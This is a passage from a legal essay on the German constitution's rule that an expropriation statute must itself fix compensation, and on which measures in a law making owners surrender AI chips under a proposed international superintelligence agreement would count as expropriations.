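# Germany's rule that an expropriation law must itself fix the compensation, and what it means for a law on surrendering AI chips

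## What the clause says and why it was written

Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, protects private property and sets conditions for the state to take it. The state may expropriate, which roughly means acquiring a specific property right from its owner for a public purpose, only by or under a statute that itself fixes the type and extent of the compensation. German lawyers call this requirement the *Junktimklausel*, or linking clause, because it joins the taking and the payment in one law. A statute that expropriates without meeting this requirement is void. The clause would apply to a law obliging owners to surrender AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI systems) under an international agreement if that law transferred privately owned chips to the state.

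### The text of Article 14

Article 14 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* begins, "Property and the right of inheritance shall be guaranteed." The next sentence leaves the substance of that guarantee to legislators: "Their content and limits shall be defined by the laws." Both quotations are from the official English version, which Christian Tomuschat, David Currie, Donald Kommers and Raymond Kerr produced with the language service of the federal parliament.

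Unlike life or health, property depends on law. As Lege (2012) explains in *Art. 14 GG für Fortgeschrittene*, without laws people would merely possess things in fact, with nothing to secure that possession. Parliament can therefore restrict what owners may do with their things, generally without paying them, but what remains must still count as property. For Lege, this means that owners can draw a private benefit from the thing and dispose of it.

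Paragraph 2 sets out the social obligation of property: "Property entails obligations. Its use shall also serve the public good." Limits on owners to protect nature or historic buildings rest on this idea. The owner keeps the property but has to use it with some regard for others.

Paragraph 3 permits expropriation only for "the public good". Paragraph 2 uses the same phrase, but Lege warns against reading it the same way. In paragraph 3 it means a concrete project that serves a public task, such as a motorway or railway route.

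Under the linking clause, which comes next, expropriation may only be ordered "by or pursuant to a law that determines the nature and extent of compensation". The word "by" covers a statute that takes the property directly, and "pursuant to" covers one that empowers an authority to take it case by case. "Nature" (in German *Art*, also translatable as "type") is the form of the payment, usually money. "Extent" is how much the owner gets, or at least the standard for working it out.

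The compensation Parliament sets must reflect "an equitable balance between the public interest and the interests of those affected". If the owner and the state disagree about the amount, "recourse may be had to the ordinary courts".

Article 15, which allows land, natural resources and means of production to be transferred into common ownership, also requires the statute to fix the compensation. The research service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, treats this transfer, known as socialisation, as a separate legal institution rather than a special case of expropriation.

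### Who decides what

Germany divides its courts by subject. The "ordinary courts" hear civil and criminal cases, with the Federal Court of Justice at the top, while administrative courts hear disputes between citizens and public authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court (*Bundesverfassungsgericht*) in Karlsruhe is separate from both and rules on constitutional questions.

Suppose an authority orders a company to give up the chips in its data centre. If the company thinks the order is unlawful, say because the public good does not require it, it goes to the administrative courts. If it accepts the order but wants more money, it sues in the ordinary courts. Under the Bundesverfassungsgericht's 1968 judgment on Hamburg's flood dikes, *BVerfGE 24, 367* (named after its volume and page in the official reports), Parliament lays down the basis of valuation and the authority applies it to the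 individual case. In a dispute over compensation, the court checks whether the authority found all the relevant value factors and calculated correctly, but does not set its own standard.

Neither kind of court can strike down the statute itself. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may declare void a law enacted after the Basic Law came into force, according to an order of 9 November 1955 included in the court's *Volume 9* list of early decisions in English. A judge who considers such a law unconstitutional, and whose case depends on it, must refer the question to the Constitutional Court.

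Owners can also bring the matter before the Federal Constitutional Court themselves by filing a constitutional complaint. Normally they must first wait for an authority to apply the statute and then exhaust the other courts. Under the dike judgment, however, they may challenge the compensation rules of an expropriation statute directly. A challenge to the payment rules of a chip surrender law could therefore reach the court before the authorities had fixed any payment.

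### The Weimar model

Much of Article 14 of the Basic Law comes from Article 153 of the Weimar constitution of 1919, which also guaranteed property, let the laws define its content and limits, and attached obligations to it. Article 153 promised an expropriated owner "appropriate" compensation but, unlike Article 14, allowed a statute of the Reich, the German national state, to provide otherwise. A Reich statute could also bar the owner from going to court.

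In the dike judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht described how judges had applied Article 153. They had no procedure for testing expropriation statutes against fundamental rights, and they could review individual takings only within narrow limits. So the Reichsgericht, the highest ordinary court of the time, protected owners through compensation instead, and the right to property largely became a right to be paid. The court awarded compensation even where a statute took the property directly, although Article 153 mentioned only expropriation "on a statutory basis". It also broadened the concept of expropriation, read "appropriate" compensation as full compensation, and refused to let the general welfare reduce the sum.

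Under this system, a statute could take property without mentioning payment. Unless the statute excluded compensation, judges awarded it later in the owner's lawsuit, and the statute remained valid. Legislators could therefore expropriate property without noticing, and the treasury would have to pay.

### What the drafters changed

In a 1951 lecture to Germany's constitutional law teachers, *Enteignung und Sozialisierung* ("Expropriation and Socialisation"), the Hamburg law professor Hans Peter Ipsen gave an early and influential account of how the Basic Law departed from this. He identified three changes. The Basic Law expressly recognised expropriation directly by statute, which the Weimar courts had accepted without clear support in the text. It barred parliament from excluding compensation or access to the courts. And it introduced what Ipsen called the "Junctim", which made the compensation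 rule a condition of the statute's validity, so judges could no longer repair an omission by awarding money later.

Ipsen also went through the records of the Parliamentary Council, the assembly that drafted the Basic Law in Bonn, and found little discussion of this. The first draft left out the Weimar exception, and nobody explained why. On 7 October 1948 the committee on fundamental questions accepted a Social Democratic amendment that would have let statutes withhold compensation, but the committee's own first-reading text did not include it. The editorial committee then tried to restore the exception almost in its Weimar form, but the committee on fundamental questions rejected this on 30 November 1948.

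The linking clause first appeared in that same meeting. An earlier draft had stated in a separate main clause that the law also regulates the type and extent of compensation. The committee turned this into a relative clause and attached it to the sentence on expropriation. This small grammatical change had a large legal effect, because expropriation now requires a law that itself regulates compensation. Ipsen could not tell from the short minutes whether the members understood this or merely wanted a smoother sentence. He also found no sign that they had considered a stricter German precedent, the Prussian constitution of 1850, which required compensation in advance.

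In May 1949 the German Party, a small conservative group, raised the question again, this time to protect owners. It worried that the formula about balancing interests might still allow compensation to be reduced to nothing. It proposed, without success, requiring "appropriate" compensation and allowing balancing only where there was an urgent public need.

The record therefore shows only that the drafters rejected one proposal to restore the Weimar exception, after an earlier amendment to similar effect had dropped out of the text. It is unknown whether they also meant the linking clause to discipline parliament, and the purposes lawyers now attribute to it come mostly from later interpretation.

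Ipsen was uneasy about the result. He wanted the Basic Law's commitment to a social state to include changing how property was distributed, and he thought Article 14(3) reflected a distrust of democratic majorities. Because statutes could no longer expropriate without compensation, the public had to pay for any reform that depended on expropriation. He said that whether this deserved praise or blame was a political question.

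As a lawyer, he responded by giving real weight to parliament's other power, to define the content and limits of property. This made the line between the two powers decisive, because the state must pay compensation when it expropriates but generally not when it defines content and limits. Ipsen correctly doubted that the search for this line would soon have a "happy end" (he used the English words). The Federal Court of Justice spent decades awarding compensation under a wide notion of expropriation, until the Constitutional Court imposed a narrower one in 1981. In 2012, Lege still counted two competing doctrines, because the Federal Court of Justice had kept its old approach in some important cases.

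### The purposes of the clause

In *Über die Verfassungswidrigkeit salvatorischer Entschädigungsregelungen im Enteignungsrecht*, a study of vague compensation provisions, Weyreuther (1980), a judge of the Federal Administrative Court, separates what the linking clause adds from what German law would require anyway. Under general principles, an authority always needs a statutory basis before it intrudes on a citizen's rights, and the statute must be reasonably definite. The clause adds the duty to regulate compensation in the same act that permits the taking. If parliament neglects this duty, the taking has no proper legal basis and the owner does not have to tolerate it.

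The purpose lawyers cite most often is the warning function. Legislators who have to write a compensation rule must consider, before they vote, whether their bill expropriates anyone and what that will cost. Ipsen compared the duty to compensate to a mortgage on any expropriation, which the public pays unless a private company benefits from the taking.

The clause is also meant to keep the decision with parliament. If officials or judges could set the terms of payment, they would in effect be committing public money that parliament had never considered. The dike judgment therefore bars both from determining the basis of compensation. Rozek (1998), in *Die Unterscheidung von Eigentumsbindung und Enteignung*, distinguishes two reservations in favour of parliament, one derived from the owner's fundamental right and one institutional, and lists them beside the warning function and the "linking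 function" proper.

The linking clause lets owners see from the statute what compensation they can expect, without first having to win a lawsuit over whether they are owed any. Article 14 protects an owner's hold on the property itself as long as no expropriation is permissible. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held in 1968 that once an expropriation is permissible, this protection becomes a guarantee of the property's value, and parliament can neither restrict nor withdraw the right to compensation that meets the constitutional standard.

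The warning may have limited effect. In the same judgment, the Court remarked that, in experience, the duty to compensate is only a limited obstacle to expropriation. It put much more weight on whether the state may take the property at all, and on the owner's chance to have a court examine that. The warning also depends on legislators suspecting that their bill might expropriate someone, which is hard when the concept of expropriation is blurred. Weyreuther discusses both this blurring and the difficulty of foreseeing a law's effects. Legislators would hardly overlook the taking in a bill ordering owners to hand their chips to the state, so the clause would mainly force them to face the cost of compensation.

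### Statutes older than the Basic Law

The linking clause applies only to statutes enacted after the Basic Law came into force. The exemption for earlier statutes goes back to an order of 21 July 1955, BVerfGE 4, 219, in which the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the clause in a case about a 1951 Württemberg-Baden statute on moving denazification staff into other jobs. In 1977 the Court repeated, in a sentence that Weyreuther quotes, that the rule linking expropriation to compensation does not apply to "pre-constitutional" expropriation statutes.

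The clause does not apply to laws that predate it because it guides and warns legislators as they draft, and it could not have influenced laws written before 1949. The young Federal Republic also still relied on expropriation powers from earlier periods. The landowners in the dike case, for example, pointed to a 1937 ordinance on water associations as a sufficient basis for whatever takings flood protection required. If the clause had applied retroactively, such powers could have lapsed because of a formal defect that their drafters could not have avoided.

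The Constitutional Court had already ruled the same way on a comparable requirement. Article 19(1) requires a law that restricts a fundamental right to name the article concerned, and in an order of 10 February 1953 the Court held that this duty applies only to future lawmaking.

The exemption removes only the requirement that an old statute itself contain the compensation rule. It does not entitle the state to take property under that statute without compensation. Any court may also decide for itself whether an old statute is compatible with the Basic Law, because the Constitutional Court's monopoly on striking down statutes covers only those enacted under the Basic Law. A chip surrender law would be a new statute, so its drafters would have to write the compensation rule into it.

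## What counts as an expropriation

The linking clause applies only to expropriations, so the drafter of a chip surrender law must classify each measure in the bill before deciding what to write about payment. According to Lege, any law that interferes with property under Article 14 either expropriates the owner or determines the content and limits of property. The state usually pays nothing for a determination of content and limits, but it must sometimes provide a settlement, which is a payment or other relief that keeps the burden on the owner proportionate.

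Parliament cannot settle whether a measure is an expropriation by labelling it. Rozek discusses a suggestion that a measure should count as an expropriation if the statute contains a compensation rule. This would leave parliament largely free to choose how the measure is classified, and Rozek rejects it because an ordinary statute cannot define what the constitution means by expropriation. The definition comes from the courts, which have changed it considerably since 1949.

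### Expropriation as a question of severity

The Federal Court of Justice started from a wide concept of expropriation, which Lege traces to a Reichsgericht judgment of 1927. After that judgment, the idea spread that a law regulating property becomes a power to expropriate if it lets officials single out individual owners by way of exception. The Federal Court of Justice modified this idea in 1952, in a case on housing legislation (BGHZ 6, 270). It treated the law and the official act applying it as a unit, so the act normally counted as regulation too. But if the act demanded a "special sacrifice" from the owner, it crossed a threshold and became an expropriation. German lawyers call this the threshold theory.

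For example, the authorities might forbid an owner to dig for gravel below the water table in order to protect the groundwater. The owner keeps the land, and nobody else digs there. The Federal Court of Justice still awarded compensation in such cases because the owner could not use the land in the way that made economic sense. The court had come to treat any burden heavy enough to deserve compensation as an expropriation.

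The same court also extended its jurisdiction from disputes about the amount of compensation to the preliminary question of whether an expropriation had taken place at all, for example in a 1954 judgment on a building freeze in Stuttgart. In Lege's view, this intruded on the work of the administrative courts.

The threshold theory made the linking clause hard to obey, because often nobody can tell whether a burden amounts to a special sacrifice until an authority applies the law to a particular owner. Enforcing the clause would have threatened many ordinary regulatory statutes. Rozek accuses the Federal Court of Justice of ignoring the clause. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig had tried early on to use it to define expropriation more precisely, but Rozek considers the attempt a failure.

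### Two separate categories

Rozek writes that the Constitutional Court forced a paradigm change on everyone else, and describes the court's 1968 dike judgment as an omen that lawyers at first overlooked. The change became unmistakable with two later decisions, on allotment gardens in 1979 (BVerfGE 52, 1) and on gravel extraction in 1981 (BVerfGE 58, 300).

Under the 1979 formula, which Lege quotes, the state expropriates when it acts on an individual's property to withdraw, wholly or partly, specific rights that Article 14 protects. A determination of content and limits, by contrast, sets general and abstract rights and duties, for the future, for the kinds of goods that count as property. The 1981 decision repeated most of this wording and changed the remedies open to owners.

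German lawyers call the new approach the separation theory. Under it, a restriction never becomes an expropriation, however heavily it burdens the owner, and neither does the official act that applies it. An excessive burden makes the restriction unconstitutional. Lege stresses that expropriations and restrictions differ in kind, so it makes no sense to place them on one scale. Rozek likewise concludes that any test based on severity is incompatible with the Constitutional Court's model.

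The formula was less successful than the separation it supported. As Lege points out, the contrast between abstract rules and specific rights does not distinguish expropriations from determinations of content and limits. A statute that authorises expropriating land for motorways is as general and abstract as any other. And when an authority lists a villa as a historic monument, it restricts a specific owner's specific right, yet this is a determination of content and limits.

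Lege proposes looking instead at the reason for the interference. The authority lists the villa because the villa has a quality worth preserving, while the motorway builder wants the land for a purpose unrelated to any such quality. On this view, expropriation resembles a forced contract, in which the law lets someone obtain a thing they want even though the owner will not part with it. It counts as an expropriation whatever the reason for wanting the thing, though the reason must be good enough for the expropriation to be legal.

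### The land reallocation decision of 2001

The Constitutional Court also moved towards defining expropriation as obtaining things, but it made the public purpose part of the definition. Its decision of 22 May 2001 (BVerfGE 104, 1) concerned land reallocation, a procedure for making an area fit for building. The authority pools all the plots in the area, redraws the boundaries and distributes the new plots among the owners according to their shares. Each owner completely and permanently loses the old plot and receives another.

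The Court held that this was not expropriation, although it looks like it under the 1979 formula because the owners lose specific rights. The Court now limited expropriation to cases in which the state uses its sovereign power to procure goods for a concrete project that serves a public task. If the state withdraws rights to balance private interests against each other, it is determining the content and limits of property.

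Lege thinks this confuses the definition of an expropriation with its justification. Article 14(3) allows expropriation only for the public good, so a forced transfer that serves only private interests should be an unlawful expropriation. Under the 2001 approach, such a transfer is not an expropriation at all, so the strict conditions of paragraph 3 do not apply. This is a serious objection, because a public-purpose requirement does little to protect owners if it stops applying whenever the public purpose is missing.

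Lege also criticises how the Court reached its 2001 decision. In its Boxberg judgment of 1987, the Court had treated a nearly identical procedure, which rearranged land for a company's benefit, as an expropriation. In 1991, in a case about a pre-emption right in mining law, it had said that the decisive feature was the withdrawal of property and the resulting loss, "not the transfer of the withdrawn object". Lege calls it dishonest that the Court did not even cite the 1991 decision in 2001.

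The Court later conceded that its decisions had not been uniform. In the full German text of its nuclear phase-out judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), it listed three decisions, including the dike judgment, that had expressly said an expropriation does not require the state to acquire goods. After 2001 it relied on the narrower view, that acquisition is required, in a case about excluding co-heirs whom nobody could find, and then left the question open again (BVerfGE 134, 242). The nuclear operators therefore had respectable precedent for arguing that the state can expropriate without obtaining anything.

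### The test since 2016

Nuclear plant operators challenged a 2011 law, passed after the Fukushima accident, that fixed shutdown dates for nuclear plants and cancelled production allowances granted the year before. The test that a drafter has to work with is in Part C I 2 of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), which is available in official English. An expropriation requires "the deprivation of property through a change in the assignment of ownership" and always also an acquisition of goods.

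For the first part, the owner must lose a specific right that Article 14 protects, and the state must be pursuing a public task. Losing a separable part of the property is enough. Lege gives the example of a 1981 case about a cable car. The landowners kept their plots but lost a distinct right to the public authorities, which obtained easements (registered rights over another person's land) so that the gondolas could pass overhead.

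The second part requires that the same act that takes the right from the owner also transfer it to the state or another beneficiary. The beneficiary can be a private company, as long as the taking is in the public interest. If the right disappears instead, the second part is not met.

A ban on using a thing therefore does not meet the test for expropriation, even if it makes the thing nearly or completely worthless to its owner. If a law orders a reactor to shut down, the operator still owns the buildings and the site, and nobody else gains a right to run the plant. The operator loses the use of the plant and most of its value, but the first part of the test concerns who holds the right. A court considers the burden on the owner later, when it examines whether the ban is proportionate.

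The operators tried to get around this by claiming a "quantitative partial expropriation", a concept they took from a 2012 study of the phase-out by the constitutional lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl. On this view, roughly, someone who may use a thing for less time or to a smaller extent has lost a portion of the property. The Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected this unless an identifiable right, or a separable part of one, is transferred. Almost any restriction reduces the quantity of use, so if that were enough, courts would have to return to the old threshold and decide how large a reduction counts as a taking.

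The Court then applied the test to the electricity volumes. A 2002 law had allotted each plant a remaining volume of electricity, which operators could transfer to other plants. Some of these volumes would go unused because of the fixed shutdown dates. The Court held that the volumes only expressed how much the owners could still use their plants and were not separate property.

The allowances from 2010 were a slightly harder case, because parliament had deleted them from an annex to the Atomic Energy Act. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that this had the features of a withdrawal. But these allowances, too, mainly gave permission to use the plants, and in any event neither the state nor a third party had received them.

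For the same reason, the volumes allotted to Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that had already shut down when it received them, were not expropriated. The operator had obtained them in a deal with the authorities, in return for dropping a liability claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing a licence application. There was a stronger case for treating these volumes as a separate right than the others, but the Court did not need to decide the question, since nobody had acquired them. Of the two parts of the test, the acquisition of goods is clearly the harder one to argue around.

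A licence under public law is generally not property, and Article 14 does not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit. A company that loses its operating permit and expected earnings has therefore usually not lost anything that the state could expropriate.

The operators failed to establish that the law was an expropriation, but they still won part of the case because it lacked a settlement for some of their losses. The Court considered the payment rules again in September 2020 and found them unconstitutional, according to *Entschädigungsregelung für Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2021) from the exam-training publisher Alpmann Schmidt.

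### Why the Court requires an acquisition

The Bundesverfassungsgericht got little help from the text or history of Article 14(3). The wording does not mention acquisition of the property as a requirement for expropriation, but does not exclude it either. In the Parliamentary Council, the committee member Hermann von Mangoldt had referred to a commentary on the Weimar constitution by Gerhard Anschütz, who thought that expropriation did not require a transfer. The Court took this as a hint of von Mangoldt's own opinion at most, since the Council never discussed the concept in detail.

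By the end of the German Empire, the prevailing view was that the state expropriated a specific object through an individual act that transferred the right to it. The Weimar courts later stopped requiring a transfer. The Court thought the Basic Law had probably adopted the late Weimar understanding, although it called this far from clear. On history alone, the operators arguably had the better case.

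The Court based its decision on how the two categories work. Constitutional property now includes shares, copyrights, patents, a tenant's right of possession and some social insurance entitlements. Parliament must keep adjusting the rules for all of these, and sometimes has to abolish a kind of right. It has broad leeway when it determines the content and limits of property, but much less when it expropriates, because paragraph 3 fixes both the conditions and the consequences. As the concept of property grew, a wide concept of expropriation would have put more ordinary reform under these strict rules.

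This is a good reason to define expropriation narrowly, but it does not explain why the definition should require acquisition. To explain that, the Court looked at cases in which a state takes property it does not want. Usually, it said, something is wrong with the property, or the public perceives it as a burden. Its examples were the proceeds of crime (BVerfGE 110, 1), certain dog breeds that a federal law banned from import and transport (BVerfGE 110, 141), and objects that the authorities seize as evidence. Since property carries social obligations under Article 14(2), owners must in principle accept such losses without compensation.

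Two of these examples are weak tests of the requirement of acquisition. A ban on importing a dog does not take a dog away from anyone who already keeps one in Germany, and investigators generally return evidence when they no longer need it.

A transfer of ownership to the state does not seem to be enough for an expropriation. The state must apparently also take the thing in order to put it to some public use. Under German criminal law, ownership of confiscated proceeds of crime passes to the state once the order is final. The Court did not treat this as an expropriation, which would have allowed the convicted person to demand compensation, because the state has no inherent interest in acquiring the object. The Court did not include this requirement in its two-part formula, so a drafter who has read only the headnotes could easily miss it. It would matter if a law required owners to deliver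 chips to an agency whose only task was to destroy them.

A 1966 decision on rabies (BVerfGE 20, 351) fits the test easily. The law on animal diseases allowed the authorities to kill dogs suspected of having the disease. The owner lost the dog completely, perhaps needlessly if it was healthy, but nobody received it. Lege uses the case to show that even a total loss is not enough to make a measure an expropriation. The law responded to a danger that came from the dog itself, and the official who ordered the killing was applying a determination of content and limits.

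The Court added that its definition draws a clear line and explains existing practice consistently. Nobody disputes that the state can generally confiscate or destroy seized goods under criminal and police law without paying for them. If loss of ownership were enough to make a measure an expropriation, each of these powers would need a special exception.

Still, the definition reaches further than the examples that support it. A rabid dog is dangerous, and stolen money never properly belonged to the thief, but a state might also destroy harmless, lawfully bought goods simply because it wants fewer of them on the market. Under the definition, this is not an expropriation either, because nobody acquires the goods. One could defend this result on the ground that parliament evidently sees the goods as a burden on the public interest, but that would be true of nearly anything it decides to destroy.

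### Objections to the narrow concept

The Bundesverfassungsgericht directly answered several of its critics, including Ossenbühl and his co-author Matthias Cornils, who had argued that an owner can suffer a special sacrifice without any transfer. The Court replied that a sacrifice alone is not an expropriation. This reply restates the Court's position more than it defends it, although it follows from the earlier decision to give up the threshold theory.

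Dürig in 1954 and Schwarz in 2014 argued that an owner who loses a thing does not care whether someone else gets it. The Court answered that the Basic Law's rules on expropriation were not written solely from the owner's point of view. They were also written for cases where the public takes private property for its own purposes, and they set strict conditions for doing so. It therefore matters whether the state removes a thing because it is socially harmful or takes it over to use it.

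This makes some sense, because a state is tempted to take property it can use but not to kill rabid dogs, and a duty to pay reduces that temptation. But the critics are right that the distinction does not serve the linking clause's purpose of warning legislators. Legislators who order the destruction of valuable goods may need that warning at least as much, because the state would pay compensation without gaining any property.

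The most practical objection to the narrow concept of expropriation was that it reduces the protection of owners, because it moves outright losses of property into a category where the state pays only in exceptional cases. The Court pointed out that a determination of content and limits must still be proportionate, treat owners equally and respect their legitimate expectations, and that it can require a settlement. If the state withdraws property without acquiring it, parliament must examine particularly carefully whether a settlement is needed. That depends largely on whether the owner is responsible for the reasons behind the withdrawal.

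Even before the 2001 decision, Rozek addressed the complaint that a narrow definition of expropriation merely shifts the problem from paragraph 3 to paragraph 1, and defended the narrowing as part of a modern understanding of property. But the shift puts owners at a disadvantage. If a destructive measure falls under paragraph 1, they may first have to persuade a court that the state owes them anything.

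The Court's reply did not address Lege's objection that the definition now contains part of the justification. The 2016 test still refers to public tasks, so the objection applies to it as well. Lege's example from company law shows how hard the boundary can be to draw. A shareholder who owns 95 per cent of a German company can force the remaining shareholders to sell for cash. Almost all lawyers deny that this is an expropriation, because only private parties are involved. Yet in the financial crisis, the Federal Republic used this procedure to obtain the minority shares in Hypo Real Estate, a failed bank, against the owners' will and for a public purpose.

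### Books for the state library

German publishers have long had to give libraries free copies of what they print. Lawyers were debating in the 1950s whether this was an expropriation, but the Constitutional Court did not decide until 1981, when it treated the duty as a determination of content and limits (BVerfGE 58, 137). The decision is a useful check on the 2016 test because the duty seems to satisfy both of its parts, read literally.

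A law exercise modelled on the decision, TU Dresden's *Alte Meister als Pflichtexemplar*, sets out a typical version of the rule. Within a month of publication, the publisher must deliver one copy of every printed work to the state library in Dresden, without payment and at the publisher's cost. The duty arises directly from the statute, so the library does not have to request the copy. Ownership passes from the publisher to a public institution that wants the book because collecting books is its public task. This makes the duty much closer to the motorway example than to the rabid dog example.

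The model answer from TU Dresden gives several reasons why a publisher's duty to deliver a copy to a library is not an expropriation, though it may look like one at first. The duty burdens the print run from the moment it exists, so the publisher never owns all the books free of it, and delivery only fulfils that existing obligation. The library also cannot demand a particular copy, because the publisher chooses which one to send, and the rule applies to publishers generally.

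The last two reasons are fairly weak. If the state ordered every haulage company to hand over one lorry, few people would think it mattered much that the companies could choose which one. The number of owners cannot be decisive either, because Article 14(3) expressly allows expropriation directly by statute, and a statute can affect thousands of people at once. At most, the publisher's choice supports the argument that the first part of the test is not met because the state is not withdrawing a specific right.

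The reasoning in the library cases therefore depends mainly on the burden existing from the beginning. It can be reconciled with the 2016 test because the publisher loses nothing that the law had ever granted free of the duty. The Bundesverfassungsgericht evidently saw no conflict, as it cited the 1981 decision with approval. But the argument works only for things that come into existence after the duty does. Companies that bought their AI chips before parliament passed a chip surrender law would have acquired them without that burden, so a drafter could not rely on the library cases to take those chips.

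## Which ways of removing AI chips would be expropriations

An international agreement on AI chips might require some owners only to accept cameras in their data centres, while others might lose their hardware altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the possible effects on owners. It is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

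### The draft agreement

The agreement would halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be made safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring in the member states. Training the most capable AI takes thousands of specialised chips, so many of the agreement's duties concern hardware.

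The central term is the covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 H100-equivalents). Chips count together if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or share a workload, so three servers with eight H100s each in one building are over the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A German law with the same threshold would therefore affect many owners besides the big cloud companies. The head of the Technical Body could change the threshold immediately for thirty days, and for longer with the Executive Council's approval. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower figure.

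Article V of the draft gives each member state 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate all covered chip clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. An appendix contains a slower timetable, in which the authorities find the largest clusters on the first day but take up to two years to register the smallest. Later transfers of chips require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval.

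Owners may keep title to their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are and become monitored facilities. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 have to move, but their owners can still use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way.

Other provisions are harsher. If monitoring cannot rule out prohibited uses, the chips must be switched off. After a violation, the Executive Council can require a state to relinquish AI hardware. A state that withdraws from the agreement must either send its covered chip clusters to a place abroad that the Council approves or make them permanently inoperable. Destruction is always supervised and certified, and until it is certified, even a broken chip counts as a working one. Although a stricter agreement might call for destroying the existing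 stock, the draft does not, on the view that the extra safety would probably not be worth losing all AI chips.

The draft neither obliges states to pay owners nor sets a price. According to the commentary on Article V, the United States could seize chips under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which requires payment for private property taken for public use. An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, and buy broken chips at a reduced price so that governments can certify their destruction.

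No agreement of this kind is in force as of early December 2026, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for one was missing. The United States and China, which would have to lead it, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these reported commitments concerns the surrender of chips, so a German chip surrender law would not yet have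 an agreement to carry out.

### Applying the test to each measure

Under the two-part test, the state expropriates if an owner loses a specific property right and the state or another beneficiary acquires it for a public task. The results in the table are inferences from decisions about other kinds of property.

| Measure | Does the owner lose a specific right? | Does anyone acquire it? | Likely classification |
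| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title passes to the German state, which keeps the chips | Yes | Yes, the state | Expropriation |
| Title passes to an international body | Yes | Yes, the body | Expropriation, at least if the body uses the chips |
| Chips move, title stays | No | No | Determination of content and limits |
| Ban on use | No | No | Determination of content and limits |
| Compulsory sale or lease to a monitored operator | Yes, title or the right of use | Yes, the operator | Expropriation |
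| Destruction on the owner's site | Yes | No | Determination of content and limits |
| Surrender to the state followed by destruction | Yes | Formally, the state | Disputed |

If the German state takes title to the chips and runs them itself, say for public research, its position is the same as when it takes land for a motorway. Storage is a little less certain to count as expropriation. A state that locks the chips away until the agreement ends does not use them in the meantime, but it keeps a valuable asset that it could later use or sell. This looks more like acquiring goods than getting rid of them.

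A transfer to an international body should not change the result. The beneficiary of an expropriation can even be a private company, and nothing in the test requires it to be German. If Germany joined the agreement to protect its own population, the transfer also has a German public purpose, even though the owner could object that the body serves the interests of other states. The linking clause would still apply, because a German statute would be taking the property. But the body might want the chips only to keep them out of use, which raises the same problem as surrender for destruction. The draft avoids part of this question because it refers to sending a withdrawing state's chips into approved "control" and does not mention title.

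For smaller clusters, the draft mainly envisages moving the chips while their owners keep title. The owners lose some control but can still earn money with the chips. The new host takes custody of them but has no right to use them for its own purposes. This restricts how owners exercise their rights, and parliament can normally impose it as a determination of the content and limits of property.

The answer may differ for the building that receives the chips, which a drafter who has dealt only with the chips could overlook. Scher and colleagues expect that some facilities will need more capacity. If an authority requisitioned halls in a private data centre to house other companies' clusters, the centre's owner would lose the use of that space to someone else. As in the cable-car case, that could be an expropriation even though the owner keeps the building.

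A ban on use is the closest parallel to the nuclear phase-out. The company still owns its chips, and nobody else gains the right to run them. The ban could outlast the chips, since Scher and colleagues put their typical life at only a few years and contemplate a halt of decades, but this doesn't affect whether it counts as an expropriation. Such a ban can amount to a total loss for the owner. But the owner could still sell the chips, because the draft presumes approval for sales within and between member states. If a German law also banned sales, the owner would keep very little of what Lege regards as property, which is private benefit and the power to dispose of the thing. That would be a strong reason to doubt whether the ban was constitutional, but it would not make the ban an expropriation.

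A compulsory sale is close to Lege's view of expropriation as a forced contract. The operator gets the chips against the owner's will, and the statute forces the sale for public safety, not merely to balance two companies' interests. A compulsory lease transfers less, but it still transfers the right to use the chips for a period. Partial expropriation in favour of a private company has a precedent. In a decision of 25 January 2017 on an ethylene pipeline, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2017) declined to hear a complaint against the taking. It accepted a Baden-Württemberg statute as a sufficient basis for the taking and transport safety as a sufficient public purpose.

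Suppose instead that the statute forbids anyone without a monitored facility to own a covered chip cluster, and gives existing owners 120 days to sell. Each owner chooses the buyer and negotiates the price, and no official act transfers the chips. The statute is therefore more likely a determination of the content and limits of property, even if the deadline forces owners to sell cheaply. This argument weakens as the statute narrows the choice of buyers. If only one licensed operator exists, the duty to sell is hard to distinguish from a compulsory sale to that operator.

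A voluntary sale to the government, which the draft's appendix suggests, is not an expropriation, even if the owner's alternative were an unattractive but lawful duty to move the chips.

Destroying the chips on the owner's site resembles killing dogs suspected of rabies. Nobody receives the chips, so the linking clause does not apply. But the statute should specify what happens to the remains. The draft prohibits salvaging components unless the Technical Body authorises it. If the German authorities destroyed the processors but kept the memory, power supplies and network equipment for public data centres, they would be acquiring those parts.

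### Surrender followed by destruction

The hardest case is a law that requires owners to deliver their chips to a federal agency, transfers title to the state on delivery, and has the agency destroy the chips. A legislator might choose this because a few central sites are easier to supervise than hundreds of company server rooms.

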